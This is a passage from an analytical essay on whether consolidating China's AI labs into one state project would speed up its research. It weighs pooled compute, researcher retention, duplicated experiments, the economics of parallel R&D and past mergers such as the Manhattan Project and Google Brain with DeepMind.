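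AI models running on a lab's chips can now also do part of the researchers' work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A merged lab could run more AI assistants on its pooled chips. If better models sped up research enough, each generation would arrive faster than the last, and a one-time increase in compute could lead to a lasting acceleration.

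Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require research productivity to rise by about 15% for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate the actual rise at 9%, and suspect this is too high because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports of how much Claude helps them. Below 15%, each round of improvement adds less than the one before, so the gain is larger than the months formula suggests but still limited. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

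### How far talent can make up for chips

The AI Futures Project used similar reasoning to argue that Chinese talent can't overcome America's advantage in chips. It modelled a future in which AI multiplies the pool of research talent by 1,000 while compute stays the same, and found that progress would be only 25 times faster. It wrote that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on this scale.

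But the group's own numbers suggest that a lab would notice the gain from having two to four times the talent. If the elasticity is constant, it equals ln 25 / ln 1,000, or about 0.47. Twice the talent would then make progress 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent would make it 1.9 times as fast.

The group also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour, which it thinks agrees with its estimate. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its budget well, an input's elasticity should equal its share of spending. That makes labour's elasticity one-seventh, or 0.14, so 1,000 times the talent would make progress less than three times as fast. Labour's true elasticity is probably higher, because some of OpenAI's compute spending is for serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that salaries made up about a third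 of the cost of developing a model, which would give a tenfold speed-up. Both results suggest that talent matters less than the 25-fold estimate implies.

Other estimates vary even more. METR assumes an elasticity of roughly 0.10–0.35, based on other forecasting models and on asking people in the field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a labour share of 0.7, a figure drawn from American spending on all research. AI labs spend a far larger share on equipment, so 0.7 is almost certainly too high for them.

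| Basis of the estimate | Labour's elasticity | Speed with 2 times the talent | Speed with 4 times the talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 1,000-to-25 result | 0.47 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| AI Futures Project, OpenAI's budget | 0.14 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| METR's assumptions | 0.10–0.35 | 1.1–1.3 | 1.1–1.6 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research in general | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

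These calculations all assume that the elasticity stays the same however many researchers a lab has, so each of the roughly ten doublings in a thousandfold increase raises speed by the same proportion. If researchers and chips are complements, the first few doublings help more, because the lab still has spare chips for new people to use. The AI Futures Project's newer model has slight complementarity. A production function with that much complementarity, set so that 1,000 times the talent still gives 25 times the speed, gives 1.5 times the speed for twice the talent and 2.2 times for four times the talent. Labour's elasticity starts at 0.59 and falls to 0.34 as talent increases.

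The constant also doesn't separate the number of researchers from their quality. In the AI Futures Project's example, each new AI researcher is as good as the best humans. If one of these is worth four average researchers, the talent pool has effectively grown 4,000-fold, and the elasticity drops to 0.39. Having two to four times as many average researchers would then make progress 1.3–1.7 times as fast. The 25-fold result also comes from the group's older models, which its *AI Futures Model* (2025) has since replaced. The new model predicts smaller speed-ups before AI can do all of the coding.

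The AI Futures Project is probably right that more talent alone wouldn't close a large gap in compute. But its claim that a fourfold advantage in talent hardly matters depends on a labour elasticity near the bottom of the range, well below what its own model implies. This uncertainty also affects the case for a merger, because the lower the elasticity is, the more a lab gains from extra chips and the less it matters if some of its researchers leave.

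### How much duplicated work a merger would save

Labs that keep their results secret are bound to repeat some of each other's experiments. A merged lab could look up the results instead. MiniMax and Zhipu use about 80% of their research compute for work other than final training runs, so a lot of work could be duplicated.

There is no public data on how much of this work the labs repeat. Suppose that a quarter of one lab's exploratory work repeats unpublished work at another Chinese lab. Access to those results would free about 20% of its research compute, which has the same effect as multiplying that compute by 1.25. With g = 5 and a = 3, the months formula gives a gain of about one month. If a tenth of the work is repeated, the gain is less than two weeks, and if half is repeated, it is a little over two months.

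One month seems a reasonable guess, and more than two would be surprising. The AI Futures Project argues that secrets leak quickly through published papers, staff who change jobs and conversations with the models, so the labs already share many of their successes. They also don't all do the same work. Denain and Wu estimate that about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final training runs in 2025 went to a video model, which overlaps little with Zhipu's work on text. But Epoch AI notes that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so leaked ideas don't remove the need for testing.

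This saving should not be added again every year. The estimate of the computing power a merger adds already assumes that all the pooled chips do useful new work for one lab. The extra benefit comes from results the other labs produced before the merger, which the merged lab can inherit only once. After that, it has to run every new experiment on its own chips.

Some of the repetition is also worth keeping. Repeating an experiment can show whether a method that works on one lab's data and chips also works on another's, and whether a promising result from a small test holds at a larger scale. A second attempt can also turn up a way to do the same thing with less compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), several other labs built their own within months, and Epoch AI reports that some of these used several times less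 training compute. A merged lab that cancelled every experiment resembling an earlier one would miss discoveries like these. If it kept a second team to check and rework important results, that team would use some of the compute saved by merging.

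## Whether researchers can be pooled

A merger would also bring rival labs' researchers under one employer. This could help most where every lab needs the same scarce experts, such as engineers who write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a particular chip. *Eight Days in China*, White's account of visits to Chinese labs in April 2026, describes a team at Zhipu that tests every domestic chip. White also reports that Huawei was paying top undergraduates up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) per kernel. A merged lab could put the best of these engineers on one team and solve each problem once.

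Pooling researchers could also spread tacit knowledge, or know-how that people haven't written down. White found that every lab had built its own system for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Engineers from different labs could compare what had worked. Labs already share some of this knowledge publicly. ByteDance has released its reinforcement-learning software, and Alibaba's Qwen team uses it. But a shared employer doesn't guarantee openness. White heard about two teams at the same Chinese company, working on the same problem, that refused to share intermediate results because each wanted better numbers at the next internal demonstration.

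Consolidation could also help by ending bidding wars for researchers. Tech Buzz China, in *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*, reports that Guo Daya, who helped build DeepSeek's R1 model, moved to ByteDance for close to 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year. Someone close to DeepSeek put the company's annual spending at $300–500 million, so matching that offer would have cost it 3–5% of its budget. A ByteDance executive denied that figure for Guo's pay, according to Ferra.ru's *В Китае усилилась конкуренция за специалистов в сфере ИИ* (2026), so the true amount may be lower.

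Merging the labs wouldn't end the bidding for researchers, because other industries want to hire them too. Semafor's *China’s AI talent war heats up* mentions a Chinese robotics start-up that advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist.

Unlike chips, researchers can resign, emigrate or start a company, and those who stay can put in less effort. The value of pooling them therefore depends on how many would leave, and which ones.

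### Where the researchers come from

The most detailed data on Chinese AI researchers' careers concern DeepSeek. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 researchers named on the company's first five papers, 201 of whom had institutional records in OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications. Of those 201, 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 (24%) had spent time at an American one, usually for a year. A 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covered 356 researchers named on seven papers and found much the same. Among those with known affiliations, 53.5% had spent their whole recorded careers in China, and 70.3% of the contributors who had moved between countries ended up there.

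These records contain mistakes, probably because OpenAlex sometimes combines people who share a name. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Amgen. The average author had 61 publications, which is hard to believe because most of DeepSeek's staff, according to White, are in their mid-twenties. Zegart and Johnston list Wang Bingxuan among the researchers who stayed in the United States, but Tech Buzz China reports that he moved from DeepSeek to Tencent.

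Confusing people who share a name tends to add foreign institutions to a person's record, so DeepSeek's team may be even more home-grown than the study suggests. But the catalogue would miss a master's degree abroad that led to no publications. The finding that about half the authors spent their whole careers in China is probably roughly right, but the individual histories are unreliable.

Researchers who go abroad are returning more often. The Business Times' *归国者* cites an analysis by The Economist of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees, 12% had returned in 2019 and 28% in 2025. Three headhunters told the Financial Times that they had helped about 30 researchers move from the United States to China within 12 months, compared with fewer than ten the year before, according to 이's *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*.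 Fewer students may also be leaving. A careers adviser at Tsinghua University told the newspaper that about 20% of the university's engineering graduates now apply for American doctorates, down from around 50% before the pandemic.

Accounts from three headhunters and one careers adviser are weak evidence of a national trend, but they agree with the conference data. Mint's *China could yet trump the US in a global scramble* reports that the share of top-tier AI researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. The United States still attracts many of the best. Eight of 12 recruits to Meta's Superintelligence Labs in 2025 had graduated from universities in mainland China.

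Well-known researchers could therefore realistically emigrate, but most of a young workforce trained in China would probably look for other work at home. A merger could also discourage people from returning, because a merged lab would have one top job to offer instead of the nine available across nine labs. ByteDance and Tencent reportedly recruited senior researchers from Google and OpenAI by offering them control over research, teams and computing infrastructure as well as money.

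### What happens when researchers move

Chinese researchers have already been moving between labs, which gives some idea of what happens when teams change. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors*, OhmyNews' *빅테크 왕좌를 버린 인재들, 중국 AI 역사를 다시 쓰다* and VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* document most of the moves below. Tech Buzz China and The Business Times report the rest.

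| Researcher | Previous employer | Next job | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Google DeepMind | Head of research at ByteDance's Seed lab | February 2025 |
| Luo Fuli | DeepSeek | Xiaomi, where she leads the MiMo team | November 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | OpenAI | Chief AI scientist at Tencent | December 2025 |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind | Alibaba | January 2026 |
| Lin Junyang | Alibaba | Founding his own company | March 2026 |
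| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | ByteDance | Reported by April 2026 |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek | Tencent | By mid-2026 |
| Gu Quanquan | ByteDance | Founding his own company | June 2026 |

Some of these moves clearly spread knowledge. Luo helped develop DeepSeek's V2 and now runs a competitor's entire model programme. It took her some time to reach that role, as 김 (2025), in *中빅테크, 해외활동 AI인재 ‘모시기’ 경쟁*, reported that she had already left DeepSeek by February 2025, after Xiaomi reportedly offered her 10 million yuan a year. Tencent said that activity on its Hunyuan models increased markedly after Yao arrived, though it has obvious reasons to praise an expensive recruit.

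DeepSeek has kept most of its researchers. Tech Buzz China counted 391 authors across the company's 27 technical papers and found that 25 of them, or 6.4%, had left. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) reports that the V4 paper marked 10 of its nearly 300 authors as having left.

But DeepSeek lost a larger share of its core researchers. Zegart and Johnston identified 31 people who had worked on all five early papers. At least 4 of them, or 13%, have left, about twice the overall rate. Those known to have left are Luo, Guo, Wang Bingxuan and Ruan Chong, who has since joined a smart-driving company. DeepSeek still released V4 in April 2026, after several of these researchers had left, so the departures seem to have spread its methods without breaking up the team.

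Alibaba's experience is more relevant to a merger, because a senior researcher left after learning of a planned reorganisation. OhmyNews reports that in March 2026 a senior executive told Lin Junyang, the technical head of Qwen, of a plan to split his team into separate groups for pretraining, post-training, text, images and speech. Lin announced his resignation the next day. He then began seeking investment at a valuation of about $2 billion, before he had a company or a product. His departure didn't stop Alibaba from releasing Qwen models, including Qwen 3.6-27B in April, though we can't know whether they would have been better if he had stayed.

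Tencent, by contrast, merged its language and multimodal departments in July 2026 and put Yao in charge of both, which gave him more authority. If nine labs merged, most of their research heads would stand to lose authority, as Lin did, and investors have shown that they will fund such people to start again. But some people leave without having lost a power struggle. Gu, for example, led AI for science at ByteDance while the company was putting its money into other products.

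Who leaves a lab matters more than how many leave. If labour's elasticity is between 0.10 and 0.47, as METR's assumptions and the AI Futures Project's 25-fold result imply, a lab that lost a quarter of its researchers would progress 3–13% more slowly. This assumes the researchers who left were average. Losing the few who know how to run the largest training jobs could do more damage, at least until others learned how.

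### Freedom, pay and shares

People who have only just started their careers do much of China's frontier research. White put the average age of the researchers he met at about 25, and one lab told him it had high-school students on its team. Many had learned to build training and inference systems on the job. Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) reports that DeepSeek set out in June 2026 to at least double the size of every department, advertising on social media. Junior staff are evidently not hard to find, and a merged lab could also hire more of them, but it would need experienced people to teach them.

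DeepSeek offers these recruits unusual freedom, if its founder's account is right. Fortune (2026) quotes Liang Wenfeng as saying that staff have no performance targets, that formal work should take up no more than half their time, and that "they can do whatever they want" with the rest. The remarks appear to come from a transcript of a meeting with investors, which Sinocism has published in English. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript by late July, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

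White's impression was that the lab welcomes ideas from anyone but is very much top-down, with Liang making the final decisions. Both accounts could be true if researchers choose what to explore and Liang chooses which ideas get a large share of the chips. A merged lab could copy the rule about free time fairly easily, but would find it harder to give thousands of people the same access to whoever allocates the chips.

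Liang told investors that keeping the team stable was DeepSeek's biggest challenge and mattered more than money, but he still needed outside money to keep staff. According to Yicai Global's source, rivals were offering at least double DeepSeek's pay, and staff couldn't be confident of what their shares were worth until an outside investor had paid for some. The first funding round closed in June 2026 and valued the company at about $50 billion. Tech Buzz China reports that Liang also made investors promise not to poach his staff or fund companies started by those who left.

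ByteDance pays its Seed researchers in cash, ByteDance shares and options tied to Doubao, its AI assistant. Ferra.ru reports that they could in theory earn hundreds of millions of yuan after four years. Zhipu and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, so their shares have a public price, but a sharp fall in that price gives researchers who hold shares less reason to stay. MiniMax lost roughly 65% of its market value after its peak in March, according to Tech Buzz China.

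Under a state salary scale, researchers could no longer get rich from shares, and managers could no longer match rivals' offers. Most researchers might not lose much, since White found that ordinary staff earned modest wages by American standards. The few with large shareholdings would lose the most, and they also tend to have the most offers elsewhere. The government could buy them out, but it would first have to agree on a price for shares whose value can change by billions of dollars in a few months.

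### Limits on travel

If the government fears losing researchers, it can make leaving the country harder, and it appears to be doing so. The Business Times cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had been advising leading AI experts since early 2025 not to visit the United States. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that important AI staff at private companies needed official approval for any trip abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that researchers were being asked to give their employers their passports. These later accounts all rest on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and Reuters couldn't immediately verify Bloomberg's report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*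 (Ghosh, 2026).

According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, outbound investment regulations that took effect in July 2026 restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders.

There is little evidence yet about the effect on research. The clearest example is MiroMind, an AI company that had arranged work visas in Japan and Singapore so that some of its Chinese researchers could use computing power there. Such arrangements became politically sensitive after the authorities investigated Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of its leaders from leaving China. The Business Times reports that MiroMind's backer then separated its Chinese and foreign operations, banned them from sharing code and reduced the movement of staff. One of MiroMind's founders also left, but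 because he objected to moving employees abroad.

The figures on returning researchers mostly cover the period before May 2026, so they can't show whether the limits discourage people from coming back. At least one senior researcher, Tian Yonglong, formerly of OpenAI, joined Tencent after the reports appeared. But anyone deciding whether to return now must consider that leaving again may be difficult, and the people with the best jobs abroad have the most to lose. Semafor relays Bloomberg's warning that the restrictions could also make it harder for companies to keep their engineers.

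Travel limits would reduce emigration among a merged lab's researchers but would not stop them from joining a Chinese robotics company. To prevent that, the government would also have to restrict job changes within China. The secure living quarters described in *AI 2027* would be much more restrictive than anything reported so far.

### What a state project could offer

National service attracts some researchers. Zhu Songchun returned to China in 2020, after 28 years in the United States, to found a general AI institute backed by the city of Beijing. He told state television that he could never forgive himself if his country needed him and he refused, and he wants AGI to have the same strategic status as the project that built China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. He also reportedly told a friend that he returned for resources he could never have had in America. A state project with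 most of the country's chips could offer such resources to many other researchers.

Liang too has said that China needs someone at the technological frontier, so patriotism and private ownership can go together. That weakens the case for a merger, since researchers who want to serve their country can already do so at DeepSeek. But it also suggests that many wouldn't resign just because the state became their employer.

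A merged lab might also keep nearly all its researchers if the state paid well and left teams alone. Public ownership doesn't require low salaries, and the government has already invested in DeepSeek without taking control. Tech Buzz China reports that a national fund put in about 1 billion yuan while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept all the voting power.

A merged lab that kept its teams separate would also gain less from its researchers. If the DeepSeek and ByteDance teams kept their own leaders, software and shares, they would have little more reason to exchange tacit knowledge than they do today. Shared specialists, such as engineers who write kernels, could still help every team, because that work doesn't require anyone to give up a research programme. To gain much more, the lab would have to mix the teams and choose between their leaders, and researchers would be most likely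 to leave at that point.

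## One large programme or several independent ones

Choosing between the leaders of rival teams also means choosing between their research plans. If several labs are testing different ways to make a model reason better, a merged lab can use most of its chips on one method. It will probably make faster progress if it picks the right method, but if it doesn't, there may be no other lab in China working on the alternatives.

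### The case for parallel attempts

Economists have studied this choice since at least 1959, when Richard Nelson analysed it in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* for RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He published a fuller argument in 1961. A simple example shows the idea. Suppose five labs each try a different approach to the same problem, and each has a 20% chance of success. The chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. A single programme that replaces them must have more than a 67% chance of success to be the better choice. It has five times the resources of each lab but needs only about 3.4 times the chance of success.

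*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) goes through an example from Nelson, who was also interested in time and money. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each has a 40% chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A bad design needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force tests several prototypes and finds a good one, it can finish that one.

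| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype is worth more than it costs because it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. Building prototypes one after another is the cheapest strategy, but it takes 19 months longer than building three at once. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the air force $1 million, which made building three at once the best choice. Scherer finds that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to work.

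In this example, one buyer pays for all the prototypes, so the argument supports trying several designs but doesn't require several companies. DuPont, a single firm, made 81 compounds in its search for what became nylon and took five into further experiments. Nelson also defended rivalry between firms, writing that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". But we can't tell from his calculation alone whether China needs nine labs or one lab willing to back several approaches.

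According to RAND's summary of his work, parallel attempts make most sense when the advance is large, when nobody knows which approach is best, and when a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. AI research meets the first two conditions when a lab is looking for a new method, but only partly meets the third. A small test costs much less than a large training run, but labs run so many tests that together they cost more than the final run.

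### When several attempts lose their advantage

The 67% figure assumes that the five attempts are independent, so one lab's failure doesn't change the others' chances. If they all depend on the same mistaken idea, they will all fail. Suppose there is some chance that the five labs all succeed or all fail together, and that their results are otherwise independent. If that chance is 25%, at least one lab succeeds 55% of the time. If it is 50%, the figure falls to 44%, and if it is 75%, to 32%. At 100%, five labs have the same 20% chance of success as one.

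Chinese labs' attempts are probably far from independent, because the labs read the same papers, download each other's models and hire each other's researchers. Nobody has measured how similar their research plans are, but Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, show why competitors tend to choose projects that are too similar. When most of the reward goes to the winner, a lab that tries something different gets only part of the benefit. Suppose two labs are equally likely to succeed and split the prize if both do. If one switches to a more unusual approach with the same chance of success, it becomes less likely that both will succeed and more likely that at least one will. Half of that gain goes to the other lab, which shares the prize less often, so the first lab may not switch if the unusual approach costs more.

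A merged lab would receive the whole benefit of any approach that worked, so it would have more reason than competing labs to try several. It could also cut some repeated work. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* argues that some duplication is worthwhile when success is uncertain, but that competing firms can end up with too much. However, if the same few people at the merged lab choose which projects to fund, their mistakes will affect every project, and the projects may be more alike than those of competing labs.

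Parallel attempts also do badly if each is too small. If splitting up the chips leaves each of the five labs with a 5% chance of success instead of 20%, at least one succeeds only 23% of the time, and a single programme should easily beat that. Dasgupta and Maskin make the same exception for research in which the benefits of scale outweigh those of variety. In most AI research, having fewer chips doesn't seem to reduce a lab's chances so sharply. A lab with a third of the chips would usually be months behind, and could still test new ideas. The danger is greater for methods whose value shows only in large runs, since a small lab might test one and wrongly give up on it.

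A merged lab could keep several teams to try to get the advantages of both structures. To match five independent labs that each have a 20% chance of success, it would need one team with a 67% chance, two with 43% each, or three with 31% each. If extra chips help a team a lot at first and then make less difference, two or three teams would be better than one team or five labs.

Internal teams have some advantages over separate companies. They can learn from each other's failures, and their employer can wait to see whether early attempts fail before starting more. Scherer gives an example where each project has a 5% chance of success and the aim is a 95% chance overall. The cheapest plan starts with six projects and adds more in each period, reaching 17 in the sixth. Nine competing labs couldn't easily follow such a schedule, because none would want to delay its own attempt until others had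 failed.

AI methods can also often be combined. A better way to prepare training data and a better way to use memory can go into the same model, so several successes are worth more than one. Scherer notes that this strengthens the case for parallel work. Being able to combine methods could favour a merged lab, which can do so straight away, but only if its teams share their work. The two secretive teams White heard about had the disadvantages of competition without the independence of separate companies.

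### Competition and research effort

These calculations take the effort behind each attempt as given, but competition can change how hard companies try. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994, using data on 311 listed firms. They measured competition by profit margins, with thinner margins meaning more competition, and innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents often cited. Patenting rose with competition up to the point where profit margins were about 5%, and fell beyond it.

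Innovation could itself affect competition, so they also looked at policy changes, such as privatisations and the European single market, that altered competition for mostly unrelated reasons. The pattern was much the same. Their explanation is that when firms are equally advanced, competition cuts what each earns without innovating, so each tries to get ahead. A firm that is well behind already earns little, and strong competition mainly reduces what it would gain by catching up.

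In *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) conclude that the upside-down U, which Griffith helped propose, has held up reasonably well. Some later studies contradict it. One using American data found that innovation fell as competition increased, and one using Spanish data found that innovation rose. The relationship is more often positive than negative.

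Chinese labs are close enough in ability that the lead keeps changing, which should push them to innovate. But text models earn little in China, and if margins are very thin, competition may already be past the level that most encourages innovation, so slightly less of it would help. That would be an argument for a few mergers, but combining every lab would leave only foreign rivals. The British data are also a poor guide to the effects of mergers, because Aghion and colleagues excluded firms that had been through large ones.

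### Research output after mergers

Studies of actual mergers are more discouraging. *Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) reports that the vast majority of studies of mergers between competitors found large falls in innovation. One of the most detailed studies, *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019), compared European drug companies before and after mergers with similar companies unaffected by mergers. Within four years, patenting fell by more than 40% at the merged companies and by 25% at their competitors.

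Patenting by the merged companies fell mostly in fields where both partners had been working, so some of the drop could be harmless if they had only stopped duplicating research. But that wouldn't explain why their competitors also patented less. A better explanation is that every company in the market had less reason to hurry.

Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), in *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital*, followed thousands of inventors through more than 500 drug-company acquisitions between 1988 and 2015 and compared them with inventors at companies that had not been acquired. After an acquisition, inventors were 7–17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting and 12–19 points more likely to move to another firm. Those who moved produced about 30% fewer patents over the next three years than they otherwise would have, and those who stayed produced about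 11% fewer.

The most productive inventors are normally less likely than others to stop patenting, but most of that difference disappeared after an acquisition. Inventors who worked with colleagues from the acquiring company did better, with only small, temporary declines. Collaboration may not be the reason, since these inventors had been more productive to begin with.

The evidence from other industries is more mixed. Haucap and Stiebale describe a study of hard-disk makers that found more innovation after the industry shrank from five firms to three, and another study that found fewer competitors never increased the incentive to innovate. Griffith and Van Reenen cite research showing that innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. They also cite a study of American cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree not to compete, which found more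 innovation while the cartels operated than after prosecutors stopped them. Its author thinks this was because the firms had more money for research, which could also be true of a well-funded merged lab.

Suppose a merged lab has twice ByteDance's usable compute. Under METR's assumptions about how much compute contributes to research, it would do research 1.6–1.8 times as fast as ByteDance does now. If the merger then cut its output by 40%, as at the drug companies, it would be about as fast as ByteDance is now (0.9–1.1 times). With three times the compute and the same loss, it would be 1.2–1.6 times as fast. With twice the compute and a loss of only 11%, the figure for inventors who stayed, it would be 1.4–1.6 times as fast. These figures assume that more compute means more useful experiments. If it doesn't, the merger would only slow the lab's research.

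The loss at a merged AI lab would probably be less than 40%. Drug companies often merge to save money and may close laboratories to do it. A Chinese merger would aim to increase research, perhaps with more state funding, and chips from a cancelled project could go to another one straight away. Patents are also an imperfect measure, because an AI lab may keep its best ideas secret. But most of the drug mergers joined two companies, and combining nine would be more disruptive. Four years is a long time in AI, so even a temporary slowdown could cancel out the few months that a merger might gain.

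The studies also compare merged companies' output with what the same companies would have produced separately. China's total research output could fall while its leading lab became faster, because that lab would have chips and researchers previously spread across nine labs. The US–China gap depends more on the best model than on total research. A fall in national output would still slow progress later if the leading lab had relied on other labs for new ideas.

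### Four precedents

Some governments and companies have combined research programmes. The examples below differ a lot from a merger of Chinese AI labs, but they show what happened to rival approaches once one authority controlled them.

| Precedent | Was the target known? | Did rival approaches survive inside? | How long did reorganisation take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The goal was clear, but nobody had built an atomic bomb | Yes, for both the bomb material and the bomb design | Weeks for the main change of plan in 1944, then 11 months to the first test |
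| China's nuclear and satellite programme | Yes, other countries had already succeeded | Yes, at least for the hydrogen bomb | About two and a half years from joining two theory groups to the full test |
| China's train makers | Yes, faster trains of a familiar kind | Yes, in two versions of the same train | Five months from announcement to legal merger |
| Google Brain and DeepMind | Partly, because GPT-4 had set a standard | Mostly not for the main model | Under eight months from announcement to the first Gemini models |

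The Manhattan Project, the usual argument for a single national programme, was also one of history's most expensive examples of parallel research. Scherer reports that in May 1942 American officials were supporting five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb and expected each to cost about $100 million. Four of them continued into production. The two favourites in December 1941 had been gaseous diffusion and centrifuges, but centrifuges proved too difficult, and officials cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from diffusion combined with a third method, electromagnetic separation.

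The project also kept two bomb designs. In 1944, scientists at its Los Alamos laboratory discovered that the simpler one, which fires one piece of material into another, wouldn't work with plutonium. They reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a harder design that a small group had been studying since 1943. If the project's leaders had backed only the simpler design, their plutonium would have been useless until someone developed another design. Central control worked well here largely because the leaders were willing to fund alternatives. They also had wartime budgets and didn't have to merge profitable companies.

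Zhu Songchun, the head of Beijing's general AI institute, wants China to pursue AGI the way it pursued the atomic bomb. China's leaders decided in January 1955 to build a bomb, and the country tested one in October 1964, having lost Soviet help along the way. It tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and launched its first satellite in April 1970. These were impressive results for a poor country, but other countries had already shown that each was possible.

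The hydrogen bomb work was less centralised than the programme's reputation suggests. The main weapons institute had its own theorists, and a separate group at the Institute of Atomic Energy, which came to include the physicist Yu Min, had been studying the problem since around 1961. The groups merged in January 1965 but kept exploring several approaches, and Yu's team found the successful one later that year. This is a good precedent for letting teams explore separately before combining them. But the government could measure success by whether a bomb exploded, and its scientists couldn't leave for a competitor or start their own company.

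The train makers are a better example of how the Chinese government merges large companies today. In 2000 it split a state-owned manufacturer into two companies, CSR and CNR. By 2014 they were undercutting each other for foreign contracts, so the government merged them again as CRRC in June 2015. The Fuxing high-speed train entered service two years later in two versions, one from a former CSR factory and one from a former CNR factory. The legal merger was quick, but much of the engineering stayed separate. The case is weak evidence about research speed, because the national railway operator had started the Fuxing project before the merger. The government also owned both train makers before it merged them, whereas it does not own the AI developers.

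The closest AI case is Google's April 2023 merger of its two leading AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. A year earlier, the two groups had published large language models within about a week of each other. DeepMind's Chinchilla showed that most big models had too many parameters for the amount of text they learned from. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters but trained on only 780 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

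This shows both a benefit and a drawback of having separate teams. DeepMind noticed something important that the PaLM team had missed, but too late to keep Google from using a huge amount of compute on an inefficient design. A merged lab might have found out in time, but it might also have put all its resources into PaLM and never trained Chinchilla.

The merged group released its first Gemini models quickly, in December 2023, but the two groups had reportedly begun working together on Gemini before Google announced the merger. They also already had the same owner and used many of the same chips, and their staff held shares in the same company, unlike those of ByteDance and Alibaba. We can't tell how quickly Google would have caught up without the merger, since ChatGPT's success had already given it a strong reason to hurry. Google gave up one of its two programmes, but OpenAI, Anthropic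 and Meta kept theirs, so the United States still had several labs trying different things. If every Chinese lab merged, China would have no other labs to fall back on.

All four precedents are well-known projects that achieved at least their basic aims, so they probably make consolidation look better than it usually is. They suggest that organisations can combine quickly when the goal is clear. But in three of the four, the merged organisation kept supporting more than one approach.

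### The debate over a single Western project

There is a similar debate about whether the United States and its allies should combine their own AGI projects. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the main effects on speed. Pooling compute would make the project faster, while more bureaucracy and less innovation would slow it. Some competition might continue between teams inside the project. Forethought doesn't estimate the size of these effects and says it isn't obvious which would be larger.

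Forethought also suggests that a single Western project might lead China to consolidate too, or to try to slow that project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A Chinese merger could likewise lead the United States to consolidate. If the United States gathered two-thirds of its own chips in response, its project would have about 50% of the world's compute by the AI Futures Project's figures, compared with 10% for the Chinese one. The merger could then leave China further behind, at least in the compute of its leading project. But Forethought acknowledges that China might centralise more quickly and efficiently, which would give it a temporary advantage.

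Other contributions to the debate cover speed in less detail. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a national project in which the US government races to develop advanced AI, but they leave open how it would bring in existing companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues against a Chinese version because a nationalised lab could fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute, if its best researchers left or it became slower to try new things. That is plausible given what happened to inventors after the drug mergers, but the essay doesn't specify how large the losses would have to be for the lab to fall behind.

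### Conditions that favour each structure

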